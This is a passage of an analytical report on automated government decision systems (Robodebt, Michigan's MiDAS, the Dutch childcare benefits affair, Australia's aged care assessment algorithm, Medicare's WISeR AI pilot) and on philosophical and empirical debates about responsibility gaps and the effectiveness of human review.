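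Compensation accounts for $475 million of the new settlement, and about 125,000 people have registered, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). People from whom the government collected more than they owed can take a fixed $1,750. Those who paid nothing, or no more than they owed, can take $1,000 if they show that the demand caused them loss. Anyone in these groups can instead ask for an individual assessment, with up to $50,000 for a psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after a death to which a Robodebt contributed. Services Australia expects to finish the fixed payments by March 2027 and begin the individual ones in mid-2028, according to its page *New robodebt class action settlement*. The company that funded the litigation is appealing against Beach's decision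 to halve its $71 million commission, according to Caulfield's *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (2026).

SBS News reports a total cost to the government of more than $2.4 billion. That is close to the sum of the unlawful debts and the two settlements, so most of it is probably money the government had no legal basis to demand. The original savings forecast was $1.7 billion.

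Few individuals have faced consequences. The Royal Commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the anti-corruption commission's report, found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell of Human Services intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the 2015 proposal, and Serena Wilson of Social Services intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The report found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Morrison. The anti-corruption commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution because a criminal court could not hear some of the most important evidence, including admissions they had made to investigators.

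### Fraud findings in Michigan

The American state of Michigan went further and automated accusations of fraud. In 2013 its unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). The governor, Rick Snyder, was a former venture capitalist who had promised to run the government like a business. *Technology and Public Law*, the opening chapter of a book on automated government, reports that the agency laid off staff and replaced them with the $46 million system, which collected more than $60 million in four years.

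MiDAS compared claimants' statements with other records, such as those from employers. When it found a mismatch, it sent the claimant a questionnaire that included a question about whether she had intentionally given false information. If she didn't answer within about ten days, the software entered a finding of fraud, and no official had to consider whether she had meant to deceive anyone. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using once they found work. According to the lawsuits that followed, MiDAS also made an error similar to Robodebt's by spreading a person's earnings evenly over a quarter, so someone who had started a job in the last month seemed to have hidden wages in the first two.

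The penalty was four times the amount supposedly overpaid. A claimant accused of taking $2,000 by fraud therefore faced a demand for $10,000 plus interest, which the state could collect from her wages and tax refunds. About 1,100 of the people wrongly accused filed for bankruptcy.

The 93% error rate often cited for MiDAS comes from the agency's own review of 22,427 fraud findings that the software had made by itself, about 21,000 of which were wrong. The figure is the share of those fraud findings that were false, not the share of all claims that MiDAS misjudged, and it doesn't measure how much fraud the software missed. Some people wrongly accused of fraud may still have owed money because they had been overpaid through an honest mistake.

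By 2017 the agency had more fully reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. Of 40,195 fully automated findings, 85% were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589 findings, and 44% of those were wrong, so nearly 10,000 people were falsely accused of fraud even though officials had been involved. The lower error rate suggests that staff caught some errors, although they may have handled different kinds of cases.

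In 2017, the agency settled a federal lawsuit, *Zynda v. Zimmer*, by agreeing not to use MiDAS's automated functions without human review, to reverse certain findings, and to refund the money collected on them. Another group of claimants, in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, had to litigate until July 2022 before the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people could sue state agencies for damages for violating their constitutional rights. The state settled that case for $20 million in January 2023.

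### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax administration pays parents a childcare benefit in advance and later checks whether they were entitled to it. In 2013, politicians demanded tougher controls after it emerged that gangs had used Bulgarian citizens to claim other benefits fraudulently. Over the following years, officials wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents.

One of their tools was a model that gave applications a risk score, so that officials could examine the riskiest ones by hand. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model used whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as an indicator, and judged this unlawful discrimination. The model therefore made foreign parents more likely to be investigated, but it did not decide what they owed.

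The debts were large because of how officials and judges interpreted the law. A parent who could not prove that she had paid her full share of the year's childcare costs lost the entire benefit. If she had received €9,000 and had paid €300 too little of her own share, she could have to repay all €9,000. If officials also decided that she had acted with intent or gross negligence, they could refuse to let her repay in instalments. The Council of State, the country's highest court for such disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

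Some cases began with a separate anti-fraud team rather than the model. The team investigated childminding agencies and stopped payments to hundreds of families because of the agency they used. In 2017 a lawyer inside the benefits office advised that it had acted wrongly towards one group of these families and should compensate them, but managers disregarded her memo. The National Ombudsman also recommended compensating them that year, but most waited years for the money. The parliamentary inquiry report *Unprecedented Injustice* criticised ministers, parliament and the courts in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

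### Where someone could have stopped each scheme

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who vouched for the method | Human Services in its budget proposal, and later ministers | The unemployment agency, which let software make findings alone | The tax administration, with the Council of State's support |
| Who could have checked it | Social Services, Cabinet and the Ombudsman | Agency staff, before a finding went out | Officials handling each file, the courts and parliament |
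| A warning | Legal advice in 2014 | A federal lawsuit in 2015 | A lawyer's memo and an Ombudsman's report in 2017 |
| Why it had little effect at first | Officials kept it out of the proposal and misled the Ombudsman | Each person had to contest a finding already in force | Managers set the memo aside, and case law favoured the agency |

In all three cases, the body that vouched for the method was also expected to save or recover money with it. The accountability gaps otherwise differed. In Australia, officials failed to give the Cabinet and the Ombudsman information they should have had. The tribunal had enough information to rule correctly, but its rulings affected only the individual case. Dutch parents could go to court, but for years the court agreed with the tax administration. In Michigan, the agency accused people before anyone had examined the evidence, and a person who missed the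 questionnaire could easily miss the notice of the finding too.

### Were these failures of technology?

A clerk with a calculator could have produced the false debt of $5,525, and averaging would have been unlawful even in a more sophisticated program. In 2015 Human Services ran a manual version of Robodebt that raised debts from the tax data when people did not reply. In Michigan, almost half of the fraud findings with some human involvement were wrong, and the harshest feature of the Dutch affair was a rule about repayment. This evidence suggests that bad law and bad management caused most of the harm.

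The software still greatly increased the number of people harmed. An officer who telephoned the woman in the example would have learned within minutes that she had been out of work for half the year. The savings plan depended on eliminating that call, and without automation the department could not have sent 20,000 letters a week. The program also could not detect that something was going wrong. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission's description of it as "extremely rigid", because its coded rules stayed in place until somebody changed them. It also had more ordinary defects, such as deleting income that people had already declared and counting earnings twice when an employer's name did not match. The Dutch model's use of citizenship was also a fault in the system itself, though people chose to include it.

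The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that agencies attach legal advice to proposals that go to Cabinet, and that the tribunal's successor publish important first-level rulings on benefits. For automated decisions, it called for a clear route to review, a plain-language explanation of how the process works, and publication of the business rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. It also asked the government to consider giving some body the power to monitor and audit such systems.

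Publishing the rules would probably have helped most with Robodebt, since anyone who compared them with the Social Security Act could have seen that the rules used average income and the Act used actual income. An audit might have been less useful, because auditors who checked only whether the software followed its rules could have approved it, much as the Ombudsman did in 2017.

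## What happened when governments automated decisions about care?

Australia began using a new set of coded rules to decide how much help older people get at home on 1 November 2025, a little over two years after the Robodebt Royal Commission reported. Two months later, the US government began paying companies to use AI to help review certain treatments under Medicare, the public health insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people. People could use payslips to prove that Robodebt's averaged income was wrong. Errors in these newer decisions are harder to prove because no document records how much help a frail person needs to live alone.

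### From an interview to a budget

The Australian system is called the Integrated Assessment Tool. An assessor interviews an older person about their physical, cognitive and social needs and enters the answers in a digital form, according to Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire*. The assessor can add results from 11 established clinical tests, including scales for memory, mobility and depression. Software then assigns the person to one of the eight levels of Support at Home, the national home-care programme, or to a more basic programme, or finds them ineligible for both. A separate algorithm sets their priority, which affects how long they wait for funding.

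The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home Program* data report for early 2026 lists the eight levels. In 2025–26 they were worth between about $11,000 and $78,000 a year, and level 4 was worth nearly $8,000 more than level 3.

The software applies fixed rules, according to *Aged Care Single Assessment System* by the ANAO, the federal government's auditor. The rules have three layers, which officials describe in *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a set of internal papers from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom-of-information law. The first layer concerns what a person can do, so two hypothetical women of 84 who both struggle to wash and dress would come out the same. The second concerns how far somebody is already meeting the person's needs, so a woman whose daughter comes every morning may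 get a lower level than one who lives alone. The third uses regression equations, as Allegheny County's risk score does, to adjust for "compounding factors". These factors, which might include failing memory, make one person's care more complicated than that of others with similar abilities and help.

The legally binding Aged Care Rules set out the first two layers but not the equations. In October 2025 an official wrote in an internal email that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". That was true of the type of model, since anyone with the equations could work out a result by hand. But the department did not publish information about the classification algorithm until 6 October 2026, eleven months after the launch.

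### How assessors lost the override

The form has an override function that lets assessors replace the software's result and give a reason. Some time between May and November 2025, the department forbade assessors to use it to correct results they thought were wrong, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. Assessors could still use it to recommend residential care or short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care, but not to move someone from level 3 to level 4.

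Officials prepared a script for eve-of-launch phone calls to the organisations that employ the assessors. Callers were to say that assessors must accept the software's result for ongoing home support. The department would monitor overrides and take up improper ones as part of managing the organisations' contracts. There was no exception for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, though assessors were to consider culturally appropriate tests. If anyone asked how the department knew the algorithm would get the outcome right without the assessors' clinical judgement, the prepared answer was that the algorithm was "built on data from over 22,000 assessments".

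The department said the law required the restriction. Section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 sets the criteria for each level and, on the department's reading, allows only the level the software produces. The Department of Health and Aged Care's *Consultation draft Aged Care Rules 2025* (2025) already had a section with that number, on classification levels and criteria. The law may well explain why an individual assessor could not depart from the result, but it doesn't explain why the government chose rules that left assessors no discretion.

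The department's reason is that money for aged care is limited and standard results share it out consistently. That is a serious argument, because if assessors can change the level, a generous one may give a client $8,000 a year more than a strict one gives a neighbour with the same needs, and a client with a persuasive family may get more than one without. But consistency is much less valuable if the formula is wrong. If it gives too little weight to some condition, everyone with that condition gets too little help, and an assessor who saw the problem in the client's home can't correct it.

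### What the 22,000 assessments tested

The figure in the script comes from a three-month trial that began in April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments. The trial was mainly meant to gather data for refining the classification system. The department hired Taylor Fry, a consulting firm, to review the results. The consultants looked at whether the data were complete, whether the questions measured what they were meant to measure, and whether the sample over-represented people with high or low needs. They did not review the models that the department was building from the data.

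Taylor Fry expected the department to do substantial testing before using the model. They judged the data mainly for use in a system that would run alongside funding assessments in 2024–25, and they thought it prudent to run such a system for a while without directly affecting anyone's funding. They wrote that their review did not cover whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker. They also urged the department not to rely on their opinions alone.

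Even a trial of this size produced little data on some needs. Fewer than 3% of the assessments included the scales for incontinence or depression, or fewer than about 660 results for each. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because assessors use those scales only when a person meets certain criteria. That is sensible, but it leaves a small sample of people with those problems. Assessors also rarely used the memory tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them that the tests were important. Although the trial covered the services that assessors recommended, the department was still working out how to convert those services into funding, so it did not yet have a settled "right" budget to check a formula against.

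The department says that the algorithm is based on 22,000 assessments, while Aged Care Guide, an Australian website for people looking for care, reports that a Senate hearing was told nobody had trialled the algorithm before its launch. Both claims can be true, because the 2023 trial tried out the questions and supplied the data for the algorithm. Trying out a questionnaire on 22,000 people doesn't show that a formula later built from their answers gives each person the right level.

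As further evidence, the department later told the Commonwealth Ombudsman that more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 had informed changes to the algorithm, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). These assessments are better evidence than the 2023 trial because they were far more numerous and closer to the launch. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The number of assessments also doesn't measure accuracy. To measure it, the department could have asked experienced clinicians to set a level for a sample of those people without seeing the software's result, then counted how often the clinicians and the software agreed.

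The critique in Open Forum adds that each of the 11 clinical tests has some error, and that the errors can compound when software combines the results. Suppose three tests each put a person in the right band 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. All three will be right only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, of the time. This is a reason to check the final level as well as the individual test results. The 73% isn't the accuracy of the whole tool, because some mistakes will cancel out or be too small to change the level. According to the critique, no studies have examined whether the tool's results predict which services people need or how they fare afterwards.

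### Correcting the answers but not the formula

Soon after the launch, care providers and their clients complained that people who applied for more help as they got sicker were being assigned lower levels of support, according to The Medical Republic. The department responded that the algorithm relies on the assessor's input and does not replace it. This is accurate, but it directs suspicion first at the assessor's answers whenever a result looks wrong, and those answers are the only part the assessor controls.

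In June 2026 the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing changed how staff can correct an assessment. The new edition of its *Aged Care Assessment Manual* (2026) explains how a delegate, who formally approves the level, can send the form back to the assessor for amendment. HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) considered this inadequate. The change helps a man whose assessor recorded that he can climb stairs when he can't, but not one whose answers are all correct and whose level is still too low. It could also tempt an assessor who disagrees with a level to adjust the answers until the software produces a better one, which would distort the data the department uses to monitor the algorithm.

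An older person or her registered supporter also has 28 days to ask the department to review the decision. Aged Care Guide reports that reviewers upheld 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132. People withdrew another 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing. These figures are only a rough guide because they do not add up to the reported total. Reviewers changed about 59% of the 224 decisions they upheld or altered, so the first decision is sometimes wrong. That percentage doesn't show how often, since few of the people assessed ask for a review.

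### What the Ombudsman found

The Ombudsman's investigation was announced in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission's commissioners for human rights and age discrimination supported it and called for human oversight, transparency and accessible review (*Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*, 2026).

The Ombudsman reported on 26 October that the department had administered the system unreasonably. According to The Weekly Times' *Minister defends algorithm as watchdog finds unfair outcomes* (2026), the department had introduced the tool without a meaningful risk assessment, and the results had been unfair to some people. Assessors had no legal authority to replace a result even when they considered it clinically inappropriate. The public could not tell from the available information how answers led to results, and the Ombudsman called the tool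 a "technological black box". The department had also not complied with the Robodebt Royal Commission's two recommendations on automated decisions. According to EconoTimes, the Ombudsman welcomed the 6 October release but remained unsure whether independent experts could use it to recalculate someone's result.

The Ombudsman's findings concern how the department ran the system and what happens when a result is wrong, so they would stand even if errors were rare. The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often people got a wrong one, so neither critics nor the department can cite it as evidence of how accurate the algorithm is.

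The government accepted six of the ten recommendations. It only "noted" the Ombudsman's most important proposal, a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. Sam Rae, the Minister for Aged Care, pointed instead to a narrower route that starts on 11 January 2027. From then, an assessor can advise that the tool cannot properly assess someone with complex conditions. If a delegate in the department agrees, the person will get a different, "clinically informed" assessment.

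Rae rightly called this "importantly different" from an override. Suppose a woman has common conditions that the form covers well, but the equations give too little weight to her falls. Her assessor thinks level 3 is plainly too low. The new route may not help her, because the tool is suited to people like her and has merely produced a poor result in her case. An override would let the delegate change that result.

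Rae also argued that there had always been human oversight, since a person carries out every assessment. But assessors oversee the information entered into the software, and they object to the results it produces. His other defence was that assessments were now faster, with a median wait of under a month, against as long as ten months under the old system. This compares a typical wait now with one of the longest waits in the past. In October 2025, just before the launch, the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days, according to ANAO. An average and a median aren't directly comparable either, but waits have probably fallen by much less than Rae's figures suggest. Shorter waits would still benefit older people, whether or not the levels are right.

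### The Senate's call for an override

In November 2026 a Senate committee went further than the Ombudsman and asked for immediate changes to the law so that assessors could override the algorithm. In its interim report, the committee blamed flawed scoring for severe delays in care, higher costs and older people ending up in hospital, according to *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026). Anne Ruston, the opposition's aged care spokeswoman, had already introduced a bill to restore the override.

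The committee's claim about delays is harder to establish than its case for an override. An older person can wait for an assessment, then for funding, and then for a provider with available staff. The classification algorithm sets only the amount of funding. The priority algorithm affects the wait for funding, but so does the number of places the government pays for. HelloCare describes a 91-year-old man in Melbourne who died during a ten-month wait that the priority algorithm had assigned him. His priority score mattered only because the government had not funded a place for everyone at once. With places limited, a better score for him would have meant a longer wait for somebody else, so judging his score requires knowing whether that person could have waited more safely.

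The government has also commissioned an independent review of both algorithms and expects to publish the report and present it to Parliament in the first half of 2027. The reviewers could produce the missing error rate by comparing the software's results with what qualified people think each person needs. If they only confirm that the code follows the Aged Care Rules, they will repeat the mistake of those who checked Robodebt's arithmetic.

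### How Medicare's AI pilot works

People have more power over the result in the American pilot, which is called Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR). The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began the pilot in six states in January 2026 and plans to run it for six years. It covers a short list of treatments that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, including skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. It excludes emergency care.

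CMS had reason to look for a new check. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose from about $250 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2024, and changes in patients' wounds are unlikely to explain so large an increase. Traditional Medicare also seldom requires approval before treatment, while the private plans that many older Americans choose instead often do.

A different company handles the reviews in each state: Zyter in Arizona, Genzeon in New Jersey, Innovaccer in Ohio, Humata Health in Oklahoma, Cohere Health in Texas and Virtix Health in Washington. A surgeon who wants to operate on an arthritic knee can first send the patient's records to the company. The company uses AI to help compare the records with Medicare's existing coverage rules, such as a requirement that the patient has tried other treatments. If the records meet the rules, the company gives provisional approval.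 If they don't seem to, a suitably licensed clinician must review the case before the company can turn it down.

After a refusal, the surgeon can resubmit the request with more evidence or ask to discuss the case with a clinician at the company. She can also operate anyway. Medicare will then normally refuse to pay, and she or the patient can take only that second refusal through the ordinary appeals process. A surgeon who skips the advance request faces a similar review after the operation, before Medicare pays. The pilot therefore doesn't forbid any treatment, but few surgeons will want to operate when they expect not to be paid, and a patient whose surgeon declines to operate has no refused claim to appeal.

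### What the companies earn from a refusal

CMS pays each company a share of the spending its reviews prevent, adjusted for the quality of its work. If a refusal is later overturned on appeal, the company loses its payment for that refusal. CMS intends this rule to discourage wrongful refusals, but how well it works depends on how many patients and doctors appeal.

Suppose a company receives 10% of the spending it averts and wrongly refuses a $10,000 operation. It stands to earn $1,000. If a fraction *a* of wrongful refusals end in a successful appeal, the company's expected payment for each one is

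$1,000 × (1 − *a*).

If one wrongful refusal in twenty is successfully appealed, the company can still expect to keep $950 per wrongful refusal on average. That figure would fall to $500 only if half were successfully appealed. These rates are invented, and the company has other reasons to be careful, including the quality adjustments and the risk of losing a government contract. But taking back the payment only cancels the gain, so unless CMS adds a penalty, the company loses only what it spent on the review from the refusal itself.

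A company paid a fixed fee per request would have no such reason to refuse, though it might approve everything to save its reviewers' time. Each way of paying encourages errors, so CMS needs evidence other than the companies' savings to judge whether their decisions are right.

### Why a denial rate is hard to read

The share of requests that each company denies doesn't provide that evidence, because several things besides the AI affect it. Each state has a single company, so comparing companies also means comparing states, whose doctors may request different treatments and keep different records.

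Missing paperwork also affects refusal rates. Suppose two companies each receive 100 requests. The first refuses 30, but 20 of those lacked a scan report, and it approves them once the surgeons send one. The second refuses 15 and approves none of them later. The first company initially refused twice as many requests, but its final total is 10 and the second's is 15. Initial refusals are still worth publishing because they measure delay, and the 20 patients who had to wait for a scan report may have spent extra weeks in pain.

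Delays are ambiguous in the same way. If a request waits nine days because the company has too few clinicians, better software won't shorten the queue much, and the delay isn't evidence that the software misjudged anything. The software is at fault if it misreads a note saying the patient has already had physiotherapy and therefore recommends refusal. If the clinician then signs the refusal without opening the note, the company has failed twice, but the denial rate includes only one refusal. To tell these failures apart, CMS would need the software's recommendation as it stood before the clinician saw it, the clinician's reasons, and how long each step took.

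### A barred override and a required signature

Australian assessors are not allowed to change the result even when they are sure it is wrong. In the American pilot, a clinician must review every refusal before it goes out, so at least one person has a duty to check and the authority to stop a mistake. This can help a patient whom the software has misjudged, but how much it helps depends on the clinician's time and on his employer, which earns more when he agrees to refuse.

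The required clinician review covers only refusals. If the software wrongly recommends approval, nobody has to review it, and Medicare may pay for a useless operation that also exposes the patient to the risks of surgery. The Australian restriction also prevents assessors from lowering a level that is too high. Since the budget is limited, such errors use up money that could have helped somebody on the waiting list.

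Reviews and appeals do not show how often the system is right in either country, because they mostly involve people who were refused something and had the energy to object. The Australian department can count its assessments, and Medicare's companies can count their refusals and the dollars saved. To measure the error rate, someone would have to draw cases at random, including those in which the person got everything she asked for, and work out afresh what each person needed.

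## Does a human reviewer make someone answerable for the decision?

Agencies that use automated decision systems usually say that a person remains responsible. Australia's aged care department pointed to its assessors, who could not override the result, and Medicare requires a clinician to review each refusal. Whether reviewers can fairly answer for a decision depends on what they knew and could have changed. Some philosophers think that nobody understands or controls certain machines well enough to be blamed for what they do. If they are right, adding a reviewer does little to make anyone answerable.

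### The argument for a responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gives the best-known version of the argument. Matthias thinks responsibility is easy to assign for ordinary machines. The operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, a man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, unless the candle exploded. Matthias then argues, in five steps, that machines that learn disrupt this arrangement.

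1. Blame is fair only if a person had control, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could freely have chosen to act differently.
2. The makers of learning machines lose control of them. A programmer who writes every line can find and fix a mistake, but nobody can read what a neural network has learned from its numerical weights.
3. Some machines go on learning in use. Lifts in a tall office block may have to adapt when a conference fills the 34th floor for a week. They learn by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable.
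4. Often nobody can supervise the machine, because it works too fast, has information the operator lacks, or would cost too much to watch.
5. Society cannot do without such machines, because simpler ones can't handle the same tasks.

Suppose one of these lifts strands an executive for half an hour and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and nobody in the building caused it. It would be unjust to blame the manufacturer or anyone in the building, but people ordinarily feel that someone should answer for harm. Matthias calls this the responsibility gap.

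The argument is much weaker when an agency knowingly uses an untested tool. Suppose the benefit agency buys the fraud software that its vendor calls "90% accurate". Its officials know nobody has tried the software on ordinary claimants, but they let it stop payments, and a woman who has done nothing wrong loses her benefit. The officials could not have predicted that the software would flag her. But they knew they had no idea how many innocent people it would flag, and they could have tested it first or kept relying on caseworkers. They had enough knowledge and choice to be responsible for using the software that way.

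Matthias allows in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without proper warnings, but adds that there might have been no safer system to choose. That could be true of a vehicle exploring Mars, another of his examples, but the benefit agency already had a way of finding fraud. He also dismisses statistics about a machine's performance as "not a guarantee against errors", and so of no use in deciding who is responsible. Such statistics are little comfort to the stranded executive, but an official deciding whether to let software stop payments needs them, and she can be blamed for going ahead without them.

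The third step also fails for the many official systems that do not learn while in use. Robodebt, for example, followed fixed rules, and on Matthias's own account people can rightly be blamed for what an ordinary program does.

Matthias's argument is stronger when an agency has been careful. If it tested the software thoroughly, published the error rate and set up quick appeals, it might still wrong someone through an error no one could have foreseen, and perhaps nobody would deserve blame. That person could still demand an explanation and the money she is owed, because an agency can be answerable without being at fault. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes it look as though nobody is answerable in any way when nobody is to blame.

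### The reply that somebody is responsible already

In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) credit the philosophers Himmelreich and Johnson with the most obvious reply to Matthias. On this view, whoever deploys a machine known to be unpredictable is responsible for the harm, because they could have chosen not to use it for that task. Those who think the responsibility gap is real usually answer that refusing every such machine would be wasteful, since many are useful and getting safer. An agency with an untested tool can't give this answer, because it does not know whether its tool is safer than what it replaced.

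Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects the idea of a responsibility gap. According to *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, he argues that if people can trace responsibility for the harm to someone, they can hold that person responsible. If they can't, nobody is a fitting target for blame, and the demand to blame someone is mistaken. Vallor and Vierkant mention his comparison with dogs that bite. A dog is unpredictable and can't be a moral agent, but people have long known how to hold its owner to account.

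The first possibility describes the benefit agency well, since somebody approved the software. The second is less satisfying, because it removes the gap partly by definition. People who lose their rent money may still feel that someone should answer for it, even after hearing an argument that nobody is a suitable target.

Vallor and Vierkant agree with Tigard that lack of knowledge and control can't be the whole problem, because people often don't understand or control their own conduct either. Psychologists have found that hunger, tiredness and hidden bias can affect people's choices, though some of these findings are disputed. People also sincerely give false reasons for their actions. If such gaps removed responsibility, it would be hard to hold anyone responsible for anything.

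They themselves worry about what blame achieves. They think holding people responsible is justified largely because it makes them more responsive to others over time. This works only if the people held responsible are in some way exposed to those they have harmed, and large organisations often shield their staff from that. The official who approved the fraud software may never meet the woman, and any compensation will come out of public funds. Few of the people who ran Robodebt faced consequences. So Tigard may be right that somebody is responsible, but holding that person responsible may change very little.

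### Four barriers to an answer

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued in 1996 that somebody often does deserve blame for harm done with a computer, but nobody steps forward because the circumstances hide who it is or make it easy to avoid answering for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, examines how her four barriers to accountability apply to machine learning.

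The first is the problem of many hands. Different people choose the data, pick the type of model, train it and decide that it is good enough, and they often start from a model that another company built. If the system treats some group unfairly, the cause could lie at any of these stages. The benefit agency also has a purchasing officer, a manager who set the threshold for a flag and a caseworker who signed the letter. It may be difficult to divide the blame among all these people, but it should be much easier to find out who let the software go live without a test, if the agency kept a record.

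The second barrier is bugs, which programmers have long treated as a natural hazard of software for which nobody is to blame. Cooper and colleagues point out that this excuse is more plausible for statistical models, which are bound to make some mistakes. They imagine a skin cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%. Its developers can dismiss any wrong diagnosis as one of the expected 6%, and if accuracy later falls well below 94%, they can call that a bug instead of admitting negligence. An agency with an untested tool can't honestly dismiss its errors as expected, because no one has established how many to expect.

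People also blame the computer itself. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since a bullet causes harm but intends nothing. The agency may be accurate when it tells the woman that "the system flagged your case", but it leaves out who decided that a flag was enough to stop her money.

The last barrier is ownership without liability, in which software companies keep the rights to their products but use their terms of service to deny responsibility for any harm. These terms may prevent the agency from recovering its losses from the vendor, but they don't excuse the agency, which chose to accept them. The woman never agreed to the terms, but she also has no contract with the vendor and may find it very hard to get an answer from the company.

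A human reviewer is one more person involved in the decision, and an easy one to blame. Human review may therefore solve less of the accountability problem than it seems to, even though a named person has looked at the case and approved the result.

### What governments ask of reviewers

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) collected 41 laws, proposals, guidance papers and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms and sorted them by the type of oversight they call for.

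| Approach | Documents | What it asks for | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | A person takes part, or steps in afterwards if the affected person asks | A token signature is enough |
| Emphasise discretion | 14 | An official may depart from the software's result | People tend to depart from it in the wrong cases |
| Require "meaningful" involvement | 7 | The reviewer can disagree, understands the system and weighs other information | None of the documents defines "meaningful", and the evidence that these things help is weak |

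The counts cover only the documents Green collected and don't represent laws worldwide. Ten of those documents concern two controversial kinds of American risk score, and all ten stress human discretion.

Green criticizes these policies for assuming that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, when most of the research suggests that they can't do so reliably. Green also argues that the policies make matters worse, because officials who would hesitate to use a doubtful algorithm on its own feel reassured enough to use it with a reviewer. When the algorithm does harm, the blame falls on the reviewer instead of on those who chose it.

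Green's main example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green argues that this makes no sense as a safeguard. There is no reason to buy a score that may never change a sentence, and if it may change one, the court needs to know whether the score is any good, which the judge's discretion doesn't show.

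The British government has recognised the first problem in software that the Department for Work and Pensions uses to match medical information in claims for employment and support allowance, a benefit for people whose health limits their work. The department says that a member of staff reviews each case and decides. But according to *Everything, everywhere, all at once*, a Computer Weekly opinion article from early 2025, the department concedes in its risk assessment that the human decision could become less meaningful if staff simply accept the software's suggestion. This warning is useful only if someone measures how often staff do so.

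### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

*Fault Lines* (Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 people involved with AI in British public services. One of them described a colleague, a social worker, who had used a language model, Microsoft's Copilot, to summarise an assessment. When she read the summary, she found that it "called out something completely different". The interviewee said that if she had not read it, the person being assessed might not have got the right care plan.

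Her review worked, probably because the mistake was large and she knew what the assessment should say. If the summary had left out one fall or one missed dose, she might have had to reread the whole assessment to notice. The story is also second-hand. Stories of caught mistakes can't show how often review succeeds, because usually nobody finds out when a reviewer misses one.

Controlled experiments can show when people wrongly accept a machine's output, because the researchers know which outputs are wrong. Psychologists use the term automation bias for people's tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it. A person may fail to act because the machine gave no warning, or may follow its advice despite contrary evidence from the instruments or the file. Green cites a 1999 experiment by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, in which people flew a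 simulated aircraft with or without a computer that monitored the instruments. The computer was reliable but not perfect, and people who had it did worse at monitoring than those without it. According to a later review that Green also cites, training and explicit instructions to check the machine do not get rid of the bias.

Police in London had a similar problem outside the laboratory when they tried live face recognition, which compares passers-by with a list of wanted people. Officers had to decide whether each match was believable, and they judged matches to be correct about three times as often as they actually were. In Michigan, too, many fraud findings were false despite human involvement.

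Explaining a machine's reasoning to reviewers may make them worse at catching its mistakes. In experiments Green cites, explanations made people more willing to trust wrong recommendations, in one case even when the explanation had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. This may be a bigger problem with language models, which can produce a fluent reason for almost anything. Vallor and Vierkant note that such models often make up an explanation when someone asks about their mistakes.

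Some results are more encouraging. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied a period when a fault caused Allegheny County's child-welfare software to show staff some wrong scores. The staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, and Green accepts that they overrode many of the errors. They had information of their own, such as what the caller had said about the child. Experiments have also found that people use an algorithm's advice better if they have to make a preliminary decision before seeing it.

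Nearly all of this evidence predates today's language models, and many of the experiments used volunteers predicting an outcome from a short description. An experienced caseworker may do better than a volunteer, though she may also have many more files to finish that day. The research gives good reason to doubt that human review works simply by being in place, but an agency can't use it to predict how well its own staff would do with its own software.

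### Rejecting the right results

A useful reviewer rejects the system's wrong results and keeps the right ones. How often she rejects results is a poor measure of how well she does this. In the earlier example, the fraud software flagged 5,850 of the agency's 100,000 claimants, and 900 of those flagged had committed fraud. Two reviewers could reject the same number of these flags even if one rejected 60% of the wrong flags and 10% of the right ones, while the other chose which to reject at random.

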